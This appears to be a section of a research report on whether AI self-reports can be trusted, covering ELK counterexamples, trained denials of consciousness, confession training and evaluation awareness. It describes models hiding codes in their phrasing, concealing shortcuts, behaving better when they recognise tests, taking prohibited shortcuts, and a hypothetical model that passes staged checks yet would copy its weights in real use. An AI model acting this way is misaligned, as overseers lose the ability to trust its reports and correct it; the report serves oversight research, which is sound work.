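The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and a counterexample to each of the main approaches. Three of these also bear on measures of self-knowledge:

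- Some proposals rewarded answers that were hard to predict from the video. A reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that fit the video. Its answers would be unpredictable, but no more likely to be true. The look-alike test can reward unrelated randomness in the same way.
- Others rewarded answers that helped a second AI with some task. A reporter could hide a code in its phrasing that helps the second AI, whatever the sentences mean. V-information has the same weakness, since a trained predictor might learn the code while a human reader learned nothing.
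- Others tried to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to programs that predict people. An obfuscated human simulator would escape detection.

The centre gave 32 prizes for proposals that overcame all the counterexamples it had already published, but it then found new counterexamples. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which introduces later work on the problem, still describes the problem as unsolved and notes that the most common approach is some form of asking the model.

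### Where a model's self-descriptions come from

A model can also repeat a statement about itself that its training supplied. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how small open models learned to deny being conscious. Developers first train a model to continue a huge collection of text, and then train it on much smaller sets of chosen examples so that it acts as an assistant. Šekrst counted how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears at each stage:

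| Training text | Occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| General text from before chatbots were common | 0 |
| Newer general text | 0.28 |
| Example dialogues for the assistant | 2,664 |
| Pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 4,907 |

Šekrst measured how likely the model OLMo 2 was to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with the word "feelings". The probability was 0.13% after training on about four trillion tokens of general text. It rose to 25% after further training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues.

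The finished model's answers depended heavily on how Šekrst asked. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to the plain question, but in only 15 of 25 when it had to answer in one word. When told to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25 answers. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. Removing the hidden markers that show when the assistant is speaking reduced the share of texts in which it called itself an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%.

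Šekrst argues that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations. The people who choose between two answers during training see only the text, and have no access to any feelings the model might have. Suppose that the model did have feelings. The trainers would still have preferred the same denials, and the model would have learned to produce them just as often:

Pr[denial | feelings] = Pr[denial | no feelings]

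Under Bayes' rule, a denial then doesn't change the odds that the model is conscious, and neither does a trained statement that it is. This doesn't weaken the case of a sceptic who never relied on the model's words, but a company can't cite its model's denials as evidence that the model has no feelings.

Šekrst counts a self-report as evidence only if it stays the same when just the framing of the question changes, and if "I" refers to the system that produced it. Also, either training must not have made the statement the model's default answer, or an experiment must show that the report depends on an internal state that researchers can identify independently of the report. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's experiment with altered activations as a limited example of a report that depends on such a state.

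The models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than leading assistants, so the exact pattern of answers may not hold for those assistants. Some of the framings also changed the task from answering a question to writing a story. A fairer comparison used the same question with and without a statement that the system has no inner life. Adding the statement raised the share of denials from 58.8% to 92%.

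The argument about trainers doesn't depend on the model's size, but it applies only where trainers can't check the target fact. If developers measure how often a model gives in to users' suggestions and train it to report that figure, the report is evidence because it depends on the measurement.

### Training for honest reports

Li describes recent work that trains models to explain their behaviour correctly, or to "confess" their shortcomings and hidden objectives. Unlike most methods in this section, this training aims to change the model's disposition. Li hopes that a model trained this way could eventually notice when its plan is unsafe or when it has probably made something up, and correct the problem before answering.

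The reliability of a confession depends partly on how training rewards it. If a model loses reward on a programming task whenever it admits to a shortcut, training encourages it to hide shortcuts. Developers can reduce this problem by grading the confession separately from the work, so that an honest admission doesn't lower the model's reward. They still need some way to check whether the confession is true.

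Li also points out that the training can change the behaviour the model is learning to explain, as Blandfort and Pawar found, so developers have to produce new labels along the way or accept some errors. Li adds that many explanations are too easy to guess. In "Paris is the capital of", the words "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more than "the", so a model can learn to say so without using any information about its own processing. Testing candidate questions on outside models first would help developers find ones that are harder to guess.

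Even with good labels, the model has to generalize honest reporting from facts developers can check to facts they can't. Hase and Potts found that training on one kind of influence did not always generalize to another. Christiano and colleagues' problem also arises here, since an honest model and one that reports whatever its trainers would believe can earn the same reward.

### When the model suspects a check

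Sampling gives misleading results if a model reports more honestly when it suspects a check. Suppose 5% of its reports are false in ordinary use, but it recognises nine out of ten checks and reports correctly in those. Only 0.5% of the checked reports will be false. Sixty checks then have a 26% chance of finding a false report, compared with 95% if the model recognised none of them, and the overseer would need about 600 checks for a 95% chance. If the model recognises every check, no number of checks will find a false report.

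*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of new models before their release. The technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models sometimes behaved differently when monitored. GPT-6 Astra also solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. A model might therefore work out that it is being tested without showing this in its chain of thought.

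A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct.

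This may help explain a result from peralice, who added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took a prohibited shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line mentions both a test and what it measures. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

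Models from Chinese developers have this problem too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

An overseer who knew the effect of this awareness could correct for it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit conversations, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

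If the overseer draws the sample from ordinary use after the model has reported, one source of error is removed, because nothing in the input can reveal which reports will be checked. But the check can still go wrong. Suppose a model reports that it would never copy its weights to an outside server. To check this, the overseer has to stage a situation where it could. If the model recognises the staging and behaves well, the check will confirm the report even if the model would copy its weights in real use.

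Replaying recorded inputs from real use helps, since a copy then receives exactly the inputs the original received. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of real use and simulated deployment among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests. But recordings can't cover dangerous situations that have never occurred.

An overseer could discard every staged check in which readings of the model's internals suggest that it suspected a test. If that removed 43% of the checks, the overseer would need to stage about 105 to keep 60. The remaining checks might also underrepresent the most dangerous situations, which are often the hardest to stage convincingly and which the overseer would therefore discard most often.
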